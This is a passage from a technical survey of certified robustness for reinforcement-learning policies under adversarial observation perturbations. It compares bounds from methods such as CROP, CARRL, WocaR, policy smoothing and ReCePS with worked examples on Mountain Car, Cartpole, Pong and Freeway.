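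Sun and colleagues measured certified ranges far wider than this. The narrowest for Walker, at a disturbance size of 0.2, was 0.45 wide, so the action could move by roughly 0.22 either way. Random noise on the torques would need a standard deviation of about 9 to bring the distance down to 0.01, but the motors accept only torques between −1 and 1.

The bound is worse for a deterministic policy, because the distance is 1 whenever the action changes at all. Suppose the policy outputs a torque of 0.500 at the true state and 0.501 at the disturbed one. The event "the torque is exactly 0.500" has probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the distance is 1, the same as if the torque had flipped from −1 to 1. Theorem 5 then gives a loss bound of 19,802, although the largest possible loss is 200. Zhang and colleagues call the distance "malformed" for deterministic policies and propose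 adding Gaussian noise to the actions when the policy runs. The formula above then applies again, with the same limit of 2.5 per cent.

Other results based on the same distance share the problem. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider policies whose action probabilities change by at most L_π times the size of the observation error. They measure the change as the sum of the absolute differences over all actions, which is twice the total variation distance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, observation errors of at most ε per step then reduce the total reward by at most 2L_π ε/(1 − γ)², even if the errors follow a different pattern at every time step. The theorem does not require a smooth environment, but it applies to finite sets of states and actions. A deterministic policy with continuous actions has no finite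 L_π unless it always takes the same action, because an arbitrarily small error can produce the maximum distance. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) bounds the cost of breaking safety constraints under a similar assumption.

The same obstacle arises when policies are trained to copy an expert. Some guarantees require the copy to be close to the expert in total variation distance. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this is infeasible for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

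### How far the state can drift

Total variation distance ignores how much an action changes. A bound that accounts for the size of the change requires an assumption about the environment, usually that its response is Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

Take a deterministic environment with x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x is the state and u the action, and suppose that three things hold:

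- No permitted disturbance changes the action by more than η.
- Changing the action by some amount moves the next state by at most L_a times that amount.
- If the undisturbed policy starts from two different states, one step multiplies the distance between them by at most L, the closed-loop constant.

Let e_t be the distance at time t between the attacked run and the undisturbed one. One more step multiplies it by at most L and adds at most L_a η, so

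e_t ≤ L_a η (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) = L_a η (L^t − 1)/(L − 1).

*Imitation Learning via Simultaneous Optimization of Policies and Auxiliary Trajectories* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2021) restates an earlier theorem with this sum, using a general one-step error in place of L_a η. If L is below 1, the drift never exceeds L_a η/(1 − L). If L is 1, the drift grows at most linearly, and if L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

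Two small systems show how much L matters. Both start at 0, and an adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.1.

In the stable system, x′ = x + u and the policy is u = −0.5 × x_observed. The action error is at most 0.05, and substituting the policy gives x′ = 0.5x plus that error. In the unstable system, x′ = 1.2x + u and u = −0.1 × x_observed. Its action error is at most 0.01, five times smaller, but x′ is now 1.1x plus the error. The largest possible drift is:

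| Steps | Stable system | Unstable system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.573 |
| 30 | 0.100 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 11.6 |

An adversary reaches these figures by holding the observation error at 0.1 in one direction. If the reward at each step is minus the distance from 0, the stable system loses at most 4.9 in 50 steps and the unstable one as much as 123. Without an adversary, both systems stay at 0 and lose nothing, so a test from that starting point would not distinguish them.

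A smaller action bound can even be a sign of a worse policy. If we replace the factor of 0.1 in the unstable system's policy with a k between 0.2 and 1.2, the drift never exceeds 0.1k/(k − 0.2). This limit is 0.167 for k = 0.5 and only 0.12 for k = 1.2, although the action error at k = 1.2 is 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the original policy. The policy has to react strongly to its observations to keep the system under control, so it also reacts strongly to errors in them.

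To get from drift to reward, the reward must be Lipschitz too. Suppose it depends only on the state and changes by at most L_r times the distance between two states. If γL is below 1, adding up the drift over an endless episode gives a loss of at most

L_r L_a η γ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

With γ = 0.99, that is 9.8 for the stable system. For the unstable system, γL is 1.089, so the sum has no limit. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version for Gaussian policies in deterministic environments, which replaces the distance between two runs with the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of states they visit. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so unlike total variation distance, it is small when all the changes are small.

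### Why the Lipschitz bound is often loose

In less simple systems, such as the mountain car, the bound from a single constant L can be very loose. The earlier policy sets the force to the velocity divided by 0.07, and the velocity reading can be off by up to 0.001. In the original units L is about 1.65, chiefly because every difference in velocity becomes a difference in position one step later. After 22 steps the bound on the drift exceeds 1.8, the width of the whole valley. Bounding position and velocity separately with the same equations shows that the position has drifted by less than 0.01. The single-constant bound is looser because it applies the worst-case growth in every direction at every step.

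The left-hand wall and the goal cause a different problem because they introduce jumps in the velocity and the reward. The wall stops the car at once, so two cars in nearly the same state can have quite different velocities one step later, and no finite L covers that step. Reaching the goal adds 100 points at once, so no finite L_r exists either. Legged robots have similar jumps whenever a foot meets the ground or the robot falls.

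Xie and colleagues note that it is generally hard to show that L is 1 or less unless the policy comes from a class with built-in stability. An L below 1 would also force all runs to converge, which is undesirable in many tasks. A weaker condition from control theory is incremental input-to-state stability, which *TaSIL* (2022) uses for imitation learning. *TaSIL* treats the difference between two policies' actions as a disturbance to the system that one of them controls. The condition requires the effect of different starting points to fade with time, and the effect of the disturbances to stay below a limit that depends on the largest disturbance. The distance between runs may grow temporarily, as long as it later shrinks.

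The action bound η in the formula for e_t must also hold at the states that the attacked run visits, and a check along the undisturbed run doesn't cover those. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors can grow quickly when they are small only on familiar states. In their problems, the environment is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth deterministic copy learned from the expert's runs alone can end up with an error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error on the training data. In a simulation of one such system, a policy trained to copy the expert drifted further and further away. Sending no input, or random input, gave larger errors at first, but they did not build up.

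### Searching all possible runs

When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, one can bound the total reward without constants by following every run that the adversary could cause. CROP-LORE, the part of CROP that bounds the lowest total reward, works this way.

Wu and colleagues start with the radii described earlier, within which the smoothed policy must take one of its top one, two or three actions. For a per-step budget ε, the radii at the starting state determine which actions are possible. The program tries each of these actions in the simulator, computes the radii at each resulting state, and continues until every run has finished. The lowest total reward among these runs is the certificate for ε.

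The program then looks up the smallest radius above ε at which some state in the tree would gain another possible action, raises ε to that value and explores only the new branches. A priority queue keeps these radii in order. As ε grows, the certified reward therefore stays constant until a new action becomes possible, and only then can it drop. To save time, the program also prunes branches and caches results.

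The size of the tree limits the method. If two actions are possible at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ runs, about 10³⁰. On the video game Freeway, the search gave useful bounds over a wide range of budgets, and for larger disturbances, more smoothing noise (a larger σ) always gave a higher bound. On Pong, the certified reward was above zero only when σ was small, and only over a small range of budgets.

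CROP-LORE requires a deterministic environment because each branch must lead to a single known state and reward. If the next state is random, every branch splits again into all possible outcomes, and a simulator that samples only some of them can miss the worst one. Each certificate also applies to only one starting state.

Continuous actions would give every state infinitely many branches. Trying a thousand forces from the certified range would be an attack rather than a proof, because the worst force may lie between two of those tried. Rounding the policy's output to a fixed list of actions makes the search possible in principle. If the mountain car rounds its force to the nearest 0.1, the rounded force changes once for every 0.007 of velocity, and a velocity error of 0.001 can change it at about 29 per cent of velocities. Over 100 steps, this produces about 29 branchings, or half a billion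 runs. A robot with six motors and 21 torque levels for each has 86 million possible actions at each step.

### Certifying a value estimate

A trained Q-network already estimates future reward, so one can bound its output instead of searching. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) does this with a method called CARRL, which assumes that the true state lies within a given distance of the observed one. For each action, CARRL uses linear bounds to compute a lower bound on the network's Q-value over all such states. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

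Suppose the Q-value of turning left lies between 2 and 9, and that of turning right between 4 and 6. An ordinary agent may turn left, but CARRL turns right because it picks the action with the highest lower bound. Its certificate is the highest upper bound minus the lower bound of the chosen action, here 9 − 4 = 5. Whatever the true state is, no other action's Q-value can be more than 5 above that of turning right.

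The certificate is correct about the network. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made the network equal to the optimal Q-function, Q*, but deep networks don't normally achieve this. Even if the network did equal Q*, Q*(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now and then acting perfectly with no more disturbances. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that an action that looks safe at one step can lead to a state where the next attack does great damage.

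An identity that Achiam and colleagues use can repair the argument. It expresses the difference between two policies' total rewards as a discounted sum of one-step losses. Suppose CARRL's gap is at most c at every state that an attacked run can reach, and the network's Q-values are within e of Q* for every state and action involved. The attacked agent then loses at most (c + 2e)/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy. With c = 5, a perfect network and γ = 0.99, that bound is 500, which is uninformative if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because total rewards can then differ by at most 200. The gap would have to be below 2 for the bound to be informative, and the error bound e would need a separate proof.

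### WocaR's worst-attack value

WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, includes later attacks from the start. Let A(s) be the set of actions that an adversary can obtain from the policy at state s by disturbing the observation. The worst-attack value satisfies

Q(s, a) = mean of [R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)],

where the mean is over the next state s′. This is the Bellman equation of Zhang and colleagues written in terms of actions instead of observations. Liang and colleagues prove that it has a single solution, and that the solution is the lowest mean reward an adversary can force after the first action.

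The equation also works for continuous actions. A(s) is hard to compute exactly, but the bounding methods for a single state give a box that is certain to contain it. A larger set can only lower the minimum, so solving the equation with the box still gives a valid lower bound on reward. Unlike Theorem 5, this bound penalizes a change of action only by how much it reduces the reward. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can walk home along two paths, one of which passes close to a bomb, where a small change in action that would be harmless on the other path is disastrous.

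WocaR solves the equation only approximately. It trains a second network, the worst-attack critic, to fit the equation on recorded steps, and searches for the minimum over continuous actions with 50 steps of gradient descent. If the search stops at an action that is not the worst, the critic learns a value that is too high. The critic may also be wrong at states that are rare in the training data, and an adversary may lead the agent to those states. It can overestimate or underestimate the worst-case reward, whereas a learned adversary like the one Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 can only overestimate it, apart from sampling error.

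To turn the critic into a certificate, one would have to prove that the critic's value exceeds the right-hand side of the equation by at most some ξ at every state and action an attacked run can reach. The true worst-case value would then be at least the critic's value minus ξ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.05, this bound is 5 points below the critic's value. The proof requires a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum, in place of gradient descent, and a reliable bound on the mean over next states. Recorded steps alone do not provide the second bound for states that no run has visited.

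## Certifying the total reward by adding noise to observations

The reward bounds so far start from single actions and loosen as errors build up over steps. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, does not bound actions. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation, as in the smoothed policy π̄ defined earlier, and the user runs it many times without an adversary to estimate how often it succeeds. A theorem then bounds how far an adversary with an episode budget B can lower that success rate.

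The agent needs only one noise vector and one evaluation of its network per step, whereas CROP's action certificates and median smoothing require evaluating the network on many noisy copies of each observation.

### Why the proof for classifiers fails

Adding noise to a picture before classifying it produces a round cloud of possible inputs centred on the original. A disturbance to the original moves the cloud without changing its shape, and the proof of CROP's certified radius relied on this.

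The proof used for classifiers applies to a whole episode, treated as one long input made up of the noise at every step, if the adversary chooses all its disturbances in advance. An adversary that chooses them during the episode can infer something about the noise from the agent's actions and use it to choose the next disturbance. The distribution of the noisy input then changes shape as well as shifting, so the proof no longer applies.

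An adversary can do much more harm if it reacts to the noise as the episode unfolds. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent crashes if the errors in its two readings have the same sign. With noise alone, this happens half the time. An adversary with a budget of σ that plans both disturbances in advance can raise the crash rate to at most 63.5 per cent. If it instead observes the sign of the first error and shifts the second reading by σ in the same direction, the agent crashes in 84.1 per cent of episodes.

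### Reducing every adversary to a single shift

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers adaptive adversaries, even those that know the true state and all the past noise. But the adversary must choose each disturbance δₜ before the agent draws the noise Δₜ, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who can predict the agent's random numbers.

The proof first shows that the adversary gains nothing by choosing at random. A random strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these lowers the success rate as much as the mixture does. The rest of the proof can therefore be limited to deterministic adversaries, whose disturbance at each step is determined by the history.

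The next step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that identifies the event least likely under a given adversary's attack, among all events that have probability p without an adversary. This event consists of the episodes with the lowest ratios of probability density under attack to density without an attack.

Each density is a product of factors for the environment and the policy and factors for the noise. Given the same past, the environment and the policy behave the same way with or without an adversary, so their factors cancel. What remains is

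ln(ratio) = Σₜ (2ηₜ·δₜ − ‖δₜ‖²) / (2σ²),

where ηₜ = Δₜ + δₜ is the total error in the reading at step t.

If the adversary reacts, the episodes with low ratios can form a very complicated set. Kumar and colleagues deal with this in what they call the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, by replacing the adversary with simpler ones that are at least as damaging in the worst case:

1. The adversary spends any unused budget at the last step.
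2. Hold fixed everything that happened before the last two disturbances. The noise at those two steps forms a round cloud, so only the length of the combined shift matters, not its direction.
3. A single disturbance of the same length, in one coordinate at the earlier of the two steps, therefore does as much damage as both.
4. Repeating the replacement moves the whole budget to the start of the episode.

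The adversary that remains adds B to the first coordinate of the first observation and does nothing else. The worst event for it is that the error in this coordinate stays below σΦ⁻¹(p). Without the shift this has probability p, and with it the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Hence the theorem: if an event has probability at least p without an adversary, then under any attack with total l2 size at most B,

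probability of the event ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof uses this single shift, but it isn't the strongest attack on a real agent. For example, changing one pixel in the first frame of a video game usually has no effect.

For an event with probability at most p, the matching upper limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ). In the two-step example, p = 0.5 and B = σ give a limit of 84.1 per cent, which equals the crash rate that the reacting adversary achieved.

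Actions appear in the proof only in factors that cancel, so the proof holds whether the agent chooses between three buttons or sets six torques. The policy can be deterministic, a case where the bound of Zhang and colleagues is useless. The environment doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, so the wall and the goal in the mountain car task cause no difficulty. The agent may also have a memory, and the environment need not be Markov.

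The event can be anything one can check from a record of the episode. For example, if 1 per cent of undisturbed runs hit the left-hand wall, at most 9.2 per cent do so under an attack with B = σ, even though the reward function does not depend on the wall.

### Certified success rates

Suppose a smoothed policy succeeds in 95 per cent of 10,000 runs. The sampling margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is 0.0136, so p is at least 0.936 at 95 per cent confidence. For a budget of B = σ, the certified success rate is

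Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.936) − 1) = Φ(1.52 − 1) = 0.70.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows a smaller margin and gives 0.73. The choice matters much more when failures are rare:

| Budget B | 95% success, DKW | 95% success, Clopper–Pearson | 100% success, DKW | 100% success, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| σ | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2σ | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
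| 3σ | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

All four columns assume 10,000 runs. Even if none of these runs fails, the sampling margin still allows a nonzero failure rate, which the theorem then increases. At B = 2σ, the allowed failure rate rises to 42 per cent with DKW and 8 per cent with Clopper–Pearson.

Only the ratio B/σ matters in the theorem, so doubling σ doubles the budget B for a given p, although more noise usually lowers p. Kumar and colleagues also add the noise during training so that the agent can learn to cope with it.

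### From success rates to total reward

The theorem also covers rewards that come in degrees, because "the total reward is at most x" is an event for every x. With F̂(x) and the margin ε as defined earlier, the true probability of earning x or less without an adversary is at most F̂(x) + ε. Under attack it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(F̂(x) + ε) + B/σ). If total rewards lie between a and b, the mean under attack is therefore at least

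a + ∫ₐᵇ [1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(F̂(x) + ε) + B/σ)] dx,

where any value of F̂(x) + ε above 1 counts as 1.

Take 10,000 runs in which half earn 100 points, 45 per cent earn 60, and 5 per cent earn nothing. The clean mean is 77. For B = 0.5σ:

1. The probability of earning less than 60 is at most 0.064 without an adversary and 0.153 with one.
2. The probability of earning less than 100 is at most 0.514 without an adversary and 0.703 with one.
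3. The certified mean is 60 × (1 − 0.153) + 40 × (1 − 0.703) = 62.7.

For B = σ the same calculation gives 48.0.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) argue in *ReCePS* that dividing the reward into thresholds loses information. They instead use convex optimisation to bound the mean directly, and report higher certified rewards than policy smoothing on Cartpole and especially on the video game Freeway.

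The thresholds themselves probably don't weaken the bound, since one can place a threshold at every recorded reward so that the integral loses nothing. If the exact distribution of total reward were known, no valid method using only that distribution and B/σ could improve on the integral. This is because, in an environment whose total reward falls steadily as the first coordinate of the first noise vector rises, shifting that coordinate by B attains the bound at every threshold at once. A valid improvement must therefore come from using a finite sample more efficiently or from replacing a coarse grid of thresholds.

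### Mountain Car with continuous force

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on one task with continuous actions, the mountain car. They trained the agent with DDPG for 300,000 steps and removed the fuel penalty, so an episode scores 1 if the car reaches the goal within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. They write that the agent chooses its force from the last five observations of position and velocity, but their table of network sizes lists only two inputs, enough for one observation.

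When the agent uses several frames, the adversary may disturb each frame only once, when it first arrives. The disturbance and the noise stay in the agent's memory as long as it uses that frame. Kumar and colleagues consider this restriction realistic because tampering with a sensor does not give an attacker access to frames the agent has already stored.

They also attacked agents, using the value network that DDPG trains alongside the policy. The attack searches for an observation that makes the agent choose a force with a low estimated value. It penalizes larger disturbances, which saves the budget for moments when a small change does a lot of damage. Each attacked episode took 20 to 44 seconds, while an undisturbed one took less than a second. The 10,000 undisturbed runs for a certificate take about two hours.

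Kumar and colleagues plot the certified success rates but don't give the numbers in the text. They list Pong and Cartpole, but not Mountain Car, as tasks on which the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward exceeded the reward of an undefended agent under attack. Since the outcome is success or failure, the table above shows what the theorem can certify for a given success rate. An agent that reached the goal in all 10,000 runs would have a certified success rate of 0.92 for a budget of 2σ.

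The task shows that the theorem works with continuous actions, but it is not a demanding test, because a policy can solve it without observing anything. Pushing left at full force for 40 steps and then right takes the car to the goal in fewer than 100 steps from every standard starting position. No disturbance of the observations affects this policy, which would collect more than 90 points even with the fuel penalty.

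Kumar and colleagues were aware of this problem in the video games, where the environment makes the agent's actions randomly "sticky". Otherwise, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen.

### Cartpole, one-round Pong and Freeway

The other three tasks have discrete actions. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point for each of up to 200 steps. Since the pole never recovers after falling, the total reward is the number of steps survived. Kumar and colleagues certify the probability of surviving to each step separately and add up the 200 bounds. They use Clopper–Pearson bounds, each at a stricter confidence level because there are 200 of them. This gave slightly better results than DKW.

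They trained one Cartpole agent on five frames of observations and another on a single frame, and obtained useful certificates for both. Without smoothing, the five-frame agent was much easier to attack. They attribute this to its having 20 inputs instead of four and a more complex network, which gives the adversary more to exploit.

The Pong test uses a short version of the game that ends after the first point, usually after about 100 steps. The agent sees images of 84 × 84 pixels. The smoothed agent's certified chance of winning was higher than an undefended agent's measured chance under attack. This comparison is strong because no permitted attack can push the smoothed agent's chance below the certified value, while a better attack could lower the undefended agent's chance further.

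Training on Freeway was unstable, so Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at each noise level and kept the one with the best validation score.

### A full game of Pong

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The certified score was too low to be useful, even though the agent plays the same game round after round.

The reason is that the theorem covers every possible environment, including one in which a disturbance at the first step spoils all later rewards. In Pong, the score of one round has little effect on the next, because only the momentum of the ball and the positions of the paddles carry over, so an adversary that wants to spoil many rounds has to divide its budget among them.

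A simplified game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent plays 25 independent rounds and wins each with a probability of 95 per cent when there is no attack, and the adversary has a budget of 2σ for the whole game. The theorem guarantees only a 36 per cent chance of winning each round, or 9.0 wins on average, because it allows for the full budget in every round. But if the adversary spreads its budget evenly, each round gets only 2σ/√25 = 0.4σ. The chance of winning each round is then at least 89 per cent, which gives an average of at least 22.3 wins.

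No better formula exists without further assumptions. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the agent wins if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a limit. If the limit is set so that the agent wins with probability p, then shifting that coordinate by B gives exactly the success rate in the theorem. A tighter certificate for Pong would have to use the fact that the rounds are nearly independent.

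The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the attack was limited. It averages the estimated values over 128 noisy copies of an observation to find a disturbance that works on average, and that disturbance may fail on the single noisy copy the agent acts on.

### Small errors in long episodes

An episode budget suits an adversary who strikes at a few moments better than a sensor that is always slightly wrong. A constant error of size e over H steps uses a budget of e√H, so the certified success rate is

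Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e√H/σ).

With p = 0.936 and an error of only 0.05σ at every step, the certificate weakens as follows:

| Steps | Budget used | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16σ | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.5σ | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.6σ | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 5σ | 0.0003 |

More noise helps only as long as the agent can still perform its task. In the mountain car task, an error of 0.01 in the position at each of 999 steps has a total size of 0.32. To cover this error with B = σ, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to both position and velocity. The velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the velocity reading would be almost pure noise. Rescaling the observations first allows a different noise level for each sensor, but the budget then applies to the rescaled values.

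Certifying success within 100 steps instead of 999 can avoid some of the loss. Suppose 95 per cent of runs reach the goal within 100 steps. This event depends only on the first 100 observations, over which a constant error of 0.05σ uses a budget of 0.5σ. The certified rate is 0.85, and it also holds for the full 999 steps, because a car that reaches the goal by step 100 has succeeded.

The same idea works when rewards arrive throughout the episode. The reward at step t depends only on the observations up to t, and a constant error has used a budget of at most e√t by then. Certifying each step separately, as in Cartpole, therefore certifies a higher total reward than using the full budget e√H for every step. Neither approach helps when a task gives a reward only at the end of a long episode.

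### Global smoothing in CROP

Wu and colleagues developed a similar method, CROP-GRE, at the same time as part of CROP. It uses the same smoothed policy, with one noise vector per step, but limits the disturbance at each step to size ε. The combined size of the disturbances over H steps is then at most ε√H, which takes the place of B. CROP-GRE uses the total rewards of 10,000 noisy runs to compute one bound on the mean and another on a chosen percentile.

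The bound on the mean uses a Lipschitz constant. If total rewards lie between J_min and J_max, then

mean under attack ≥ clean mean − √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H/σ,

where the clean mean is that of the smoothed policy. For a policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of 10,000 runs, a combined size of σ leaves a certified success rate of 0.14 after the sampling margin. Policy smoothing gave 0.70.

Part of the gap comes from the constant √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, which is twice as large as necessary. The average of a function with values between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.40 for a shift of σ, so the constant can be halved, which raises the certified rate to 0.54. The rest comes from applying the steepest possible slope everywhere. The success rate falls that steeply only when it is near one half, and policy smoothing follows the actual curve. Wu and colleagues call their bound on the mean too loose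 for practical use, and Mu and colleagues also found it weak in their experiments.

The percentile bound is much better. To bound the p-th percentile of total reward under attack, it takes a lower percentile of the undisturbed runs:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

The earlier driving policy earns 90 in 95 per cent of episodes and −40 in the rest. For an attack of combined size σ, the median reward is at least the 15.9th percentile without an attack, which is 90. Policy smoothing certifies a mean of only 51 for the same runs. Both bounds are correct, but the median does not reflect the bad episodes.

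A finite sample also limits how large a disturbance the percentile bound can cover. As ε grows, p′ eventually becomes so small that even the worst recorded run is not a reliable bound, and the method then gives no information. For the median of 10,000 runs, this happens when the disturbance's combined size over all steps exceeds 3.4σ. For a 500-step episode, the limit is 0.15σ per step.

CROP-GRE's bounds hold against an adaptive attacker, even though its proof treats the disturbances as fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues cite this gap in the proof as the reason the method does not work against such an attacker. But with B = ε√H, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile formula and covers adaptive attackers. It also implies the weaker bound on the mean.

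Wu and colleagues tested CROP-GRE on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a highway driving task, all with discrete actions. The percentile bound, computed for the median, was much closer to the reward under attack than the bound on the mean was. On Freeway, the median bounds of the three most robust agents hardly fell as the noise and the disturbance grew together.

Wu and colleagues consider the bounds from CROP-LORE, their search through all possible runs, tighter than those from any form of global smoothing. But CROP-GRE, which uses global smoothing, needs neither a short list of actions nor a deterministic environment, so it could also certify a policy that controls a robot with continuous torques, although they did not test one.

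## Reward bounds for other perturbations and for risk-averse goals

Policy smoothing certifies reward against one kind of attack, a shift of the observations with a limited total l2 size. ReCePS, the method of Mu and colleagues, aims to cover other kinds. It bounds how far an attack can change the distribution of episodes, then finds the lowest mean reward possible within that bound.

The approach comes from image classification. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) used it there to handle arbitrary noise distributions. *CRFL* (2021) applied it to noise added to a trained model's parameters.

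### From attacks to distributions

Let p be the distribution of the smoothed policy's episodes without an adversary, and q their distribution under some attack. The ratio z = q/p shows how much more likely the attack makes each episode. An f-divergence is the average

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(z)],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and E_p is the mean over undisturbed episodes. It is zero when the attack changes nothing.

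The set of distributions that attacks can produce is hard to describe, so ReCePS replaces it with the set of all distributions whose divergence from p is at most a threshold D. If D is large enough that this set includes every distribution a permitted attack can produce, the lowest mean reward within the set is a valid certificate. The set also contains distributions that no attack can produce, so the certificate may be lower than necessary.

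### The dual problem

The task is now to minimise E_p[zJ], the mean total reward under q, over all ratios z ≥ 0 that satisfy E_p[f(z)] ≤ D and E_p[z] = 1. There is one unknown z for every possible episode. Attaching a multiplier ν > 0 to the first condition and t to the second gives

E_p[zJ] + ν(E_p[f(z)] − D) + t(1 − E_p[z]).

For any permitted z this is at most E_p[zJ], because the ν term is negative or zero and the t term vanishes. Its minimum over all z is therefore a lower bound on the reward. That minimum is easy to find, because each episode's z appears only in zJ + νf(z) − tz. With f*(y) defined as the maximum of zy − f(z) over z ≥ 0, the lowest value of this expression is −νf*((t − J)/ν). The best lower bound is thus

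max over ν > 0 and t of  t − νD − ν E_p[f*((t − J)/ν)].

The remaining problem is convex and has two unknowns, and computing the expectation requires only the total rewards of undisturbed runs. Mu and colleagues write the same formula with η = t/ν − D in place of t.

Every choice of ν and t gives a valid bound, so a program can choose them from a rough estimate. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 runs to choose them, then estimate the expectation from 10,000 fresh runs and add a Hoeffding margin at 99 per cent confidence. Their pseudo-code sums f* over the 1,000 runs instead of averaging it, which would select poor multipliers but leave the bound valid.

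### Thresholds for Gaussian noise

For total variation distance, f(z) = ½|z − 1|. Suppose the attack shifts one observation by a vector of l2 size B. The shifted noise is denser than the original on one side of a plane midway between the two centres. The shifted noise falls on that side with probability Φ(B/(2σ)) and the original with probability 1 − Φ(B/(2σ)), so the threshold has the same form as the distance for Gaussian policies:

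D = 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1.

Li and colleagues prove this formula. Mu and colleagues print 2Φ(B/(2σ²) − 1), which must be a misprint because it is not zero when B is 0.

Replacing the rewards of the best fraction D of episodes with the lowest possible reward gives the lowest mean within this distance. The bound on the mean from repeated runs used the same operation to allow for sampling error.

The hockey-stick divergence has a parameter λ and uses f(z) = max(z − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0). With λ above 1, an attack may make any episode up to λ times as likely at no cost, and only the probability beyond that counts towards the divergence. Its threshold is

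D = Φ(B/(2σ) − σ ln λ/B) − λΦ(−B/(2σ) − σ ln λ/B) − max(1 − λ, 0).

At λ = 1 this equals the total variation threshold. Li and colleagues print ln λ/(2B) where the formula should have σ ln λ/B. The two agree only if σ = 0.5 or λ = 1, and otherwise the printed threshold is too small. For B = σ = 0.2 and λ = 2, the printed value is 0.083 instead of 0.191. A threshold that is too small leaves out some attacks, so the certificate is too high.

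### ReCePS compared with policy smoothing

Take the earlier agent that earns 100 points in half of its episodes, 60 in 45 per cent and nothing in 5 per cent, with a clean mean of 77. Ignoring sampling error, the certified means are:

| Method | B = 0.5σ | B = σ |
|---|---|---|
| ReCePS, total variation | 57.3 | 38.7 |
| ReCePS, hockey-stick with the best λ | 59.4 | 44.4 |
| Policy smoothing, a threshold at every reward | 64.8 | 50.8 |

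Policy smoothing gives the tighter bound because it limits the probability of a low reward under attack by the curve Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + B/σ), where F is the probability without an attack. The hockey-stick limit is a straight line that touches this curve at one point. In a task with only success or failure, the best λ makes the line touch the curve at F, and the two methods agree. With several reward levels, no single line can touch the curve at every level's F. Policy smoothing keeps its advantage when the bounds are computed from samples, because the Hoeffding margin that Mu and colleagues use equals the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin multiplied by the range of the estimated quantity.

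Mu and colleagues nevertheless argue that ReCePS is always at least as tight. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality with the probabilities of exceeding each threshold as weights. These probabilities add up to more than 1, but the inequality requires weights that add up to 1.

The advantage of ReCePS over policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway shrank at higher noise levels. ReCePS took 0.016 seconds per budget on Cartpole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing, and both took 0.03 seconds on Freeway. These times are negligible next to the time needed for 10,000 runs.

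Besides a coarse grid of thresholds, the choice of the lowest reward could explain the advantage. In the total variation formula, min J(τ) must be the lowest reward that any episode could produce. If a program uses the lowest recorded reward instead, the bound can never fall below that value, however large the budget. The Freeway plots extend to a budget of 0.4, which is 13σ for the agent with σ = 0.03. At 5σ, an agent that succeeded in all 10,000 runs would have a certified success rate of 0.2 per cent at the same confidence. So no valid bound of this kind can stay much above the lowest possible reward over most of that range.

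Mountain Car is the only environment in the study with continuous actions. Its agent trained with DDPG, and the results are in the appendix. Mu and colleagues' released code includes an attack on this agent with an l1 budget. The dual does not depend on the type of action, although the paper defines its decision process with a discrete set of actions.

The l1 certificates, which assume a limit on the sum of the absolute errors, do not extend what policy smoothing can certify. A disturbance with an l1 size of B has an l2 size of at most B, so the theorem of Kumar and colleagues already covers it. For a policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of episodes and B = σ, that theorem certifies a success rate of 74 per cent, while a bound based on total variation certifies only 57 per cent. Bounds based on a divergence are more useful when the noise is not Gaussian or the adversary changes something other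 than the observations.

### Certificates for changed actions

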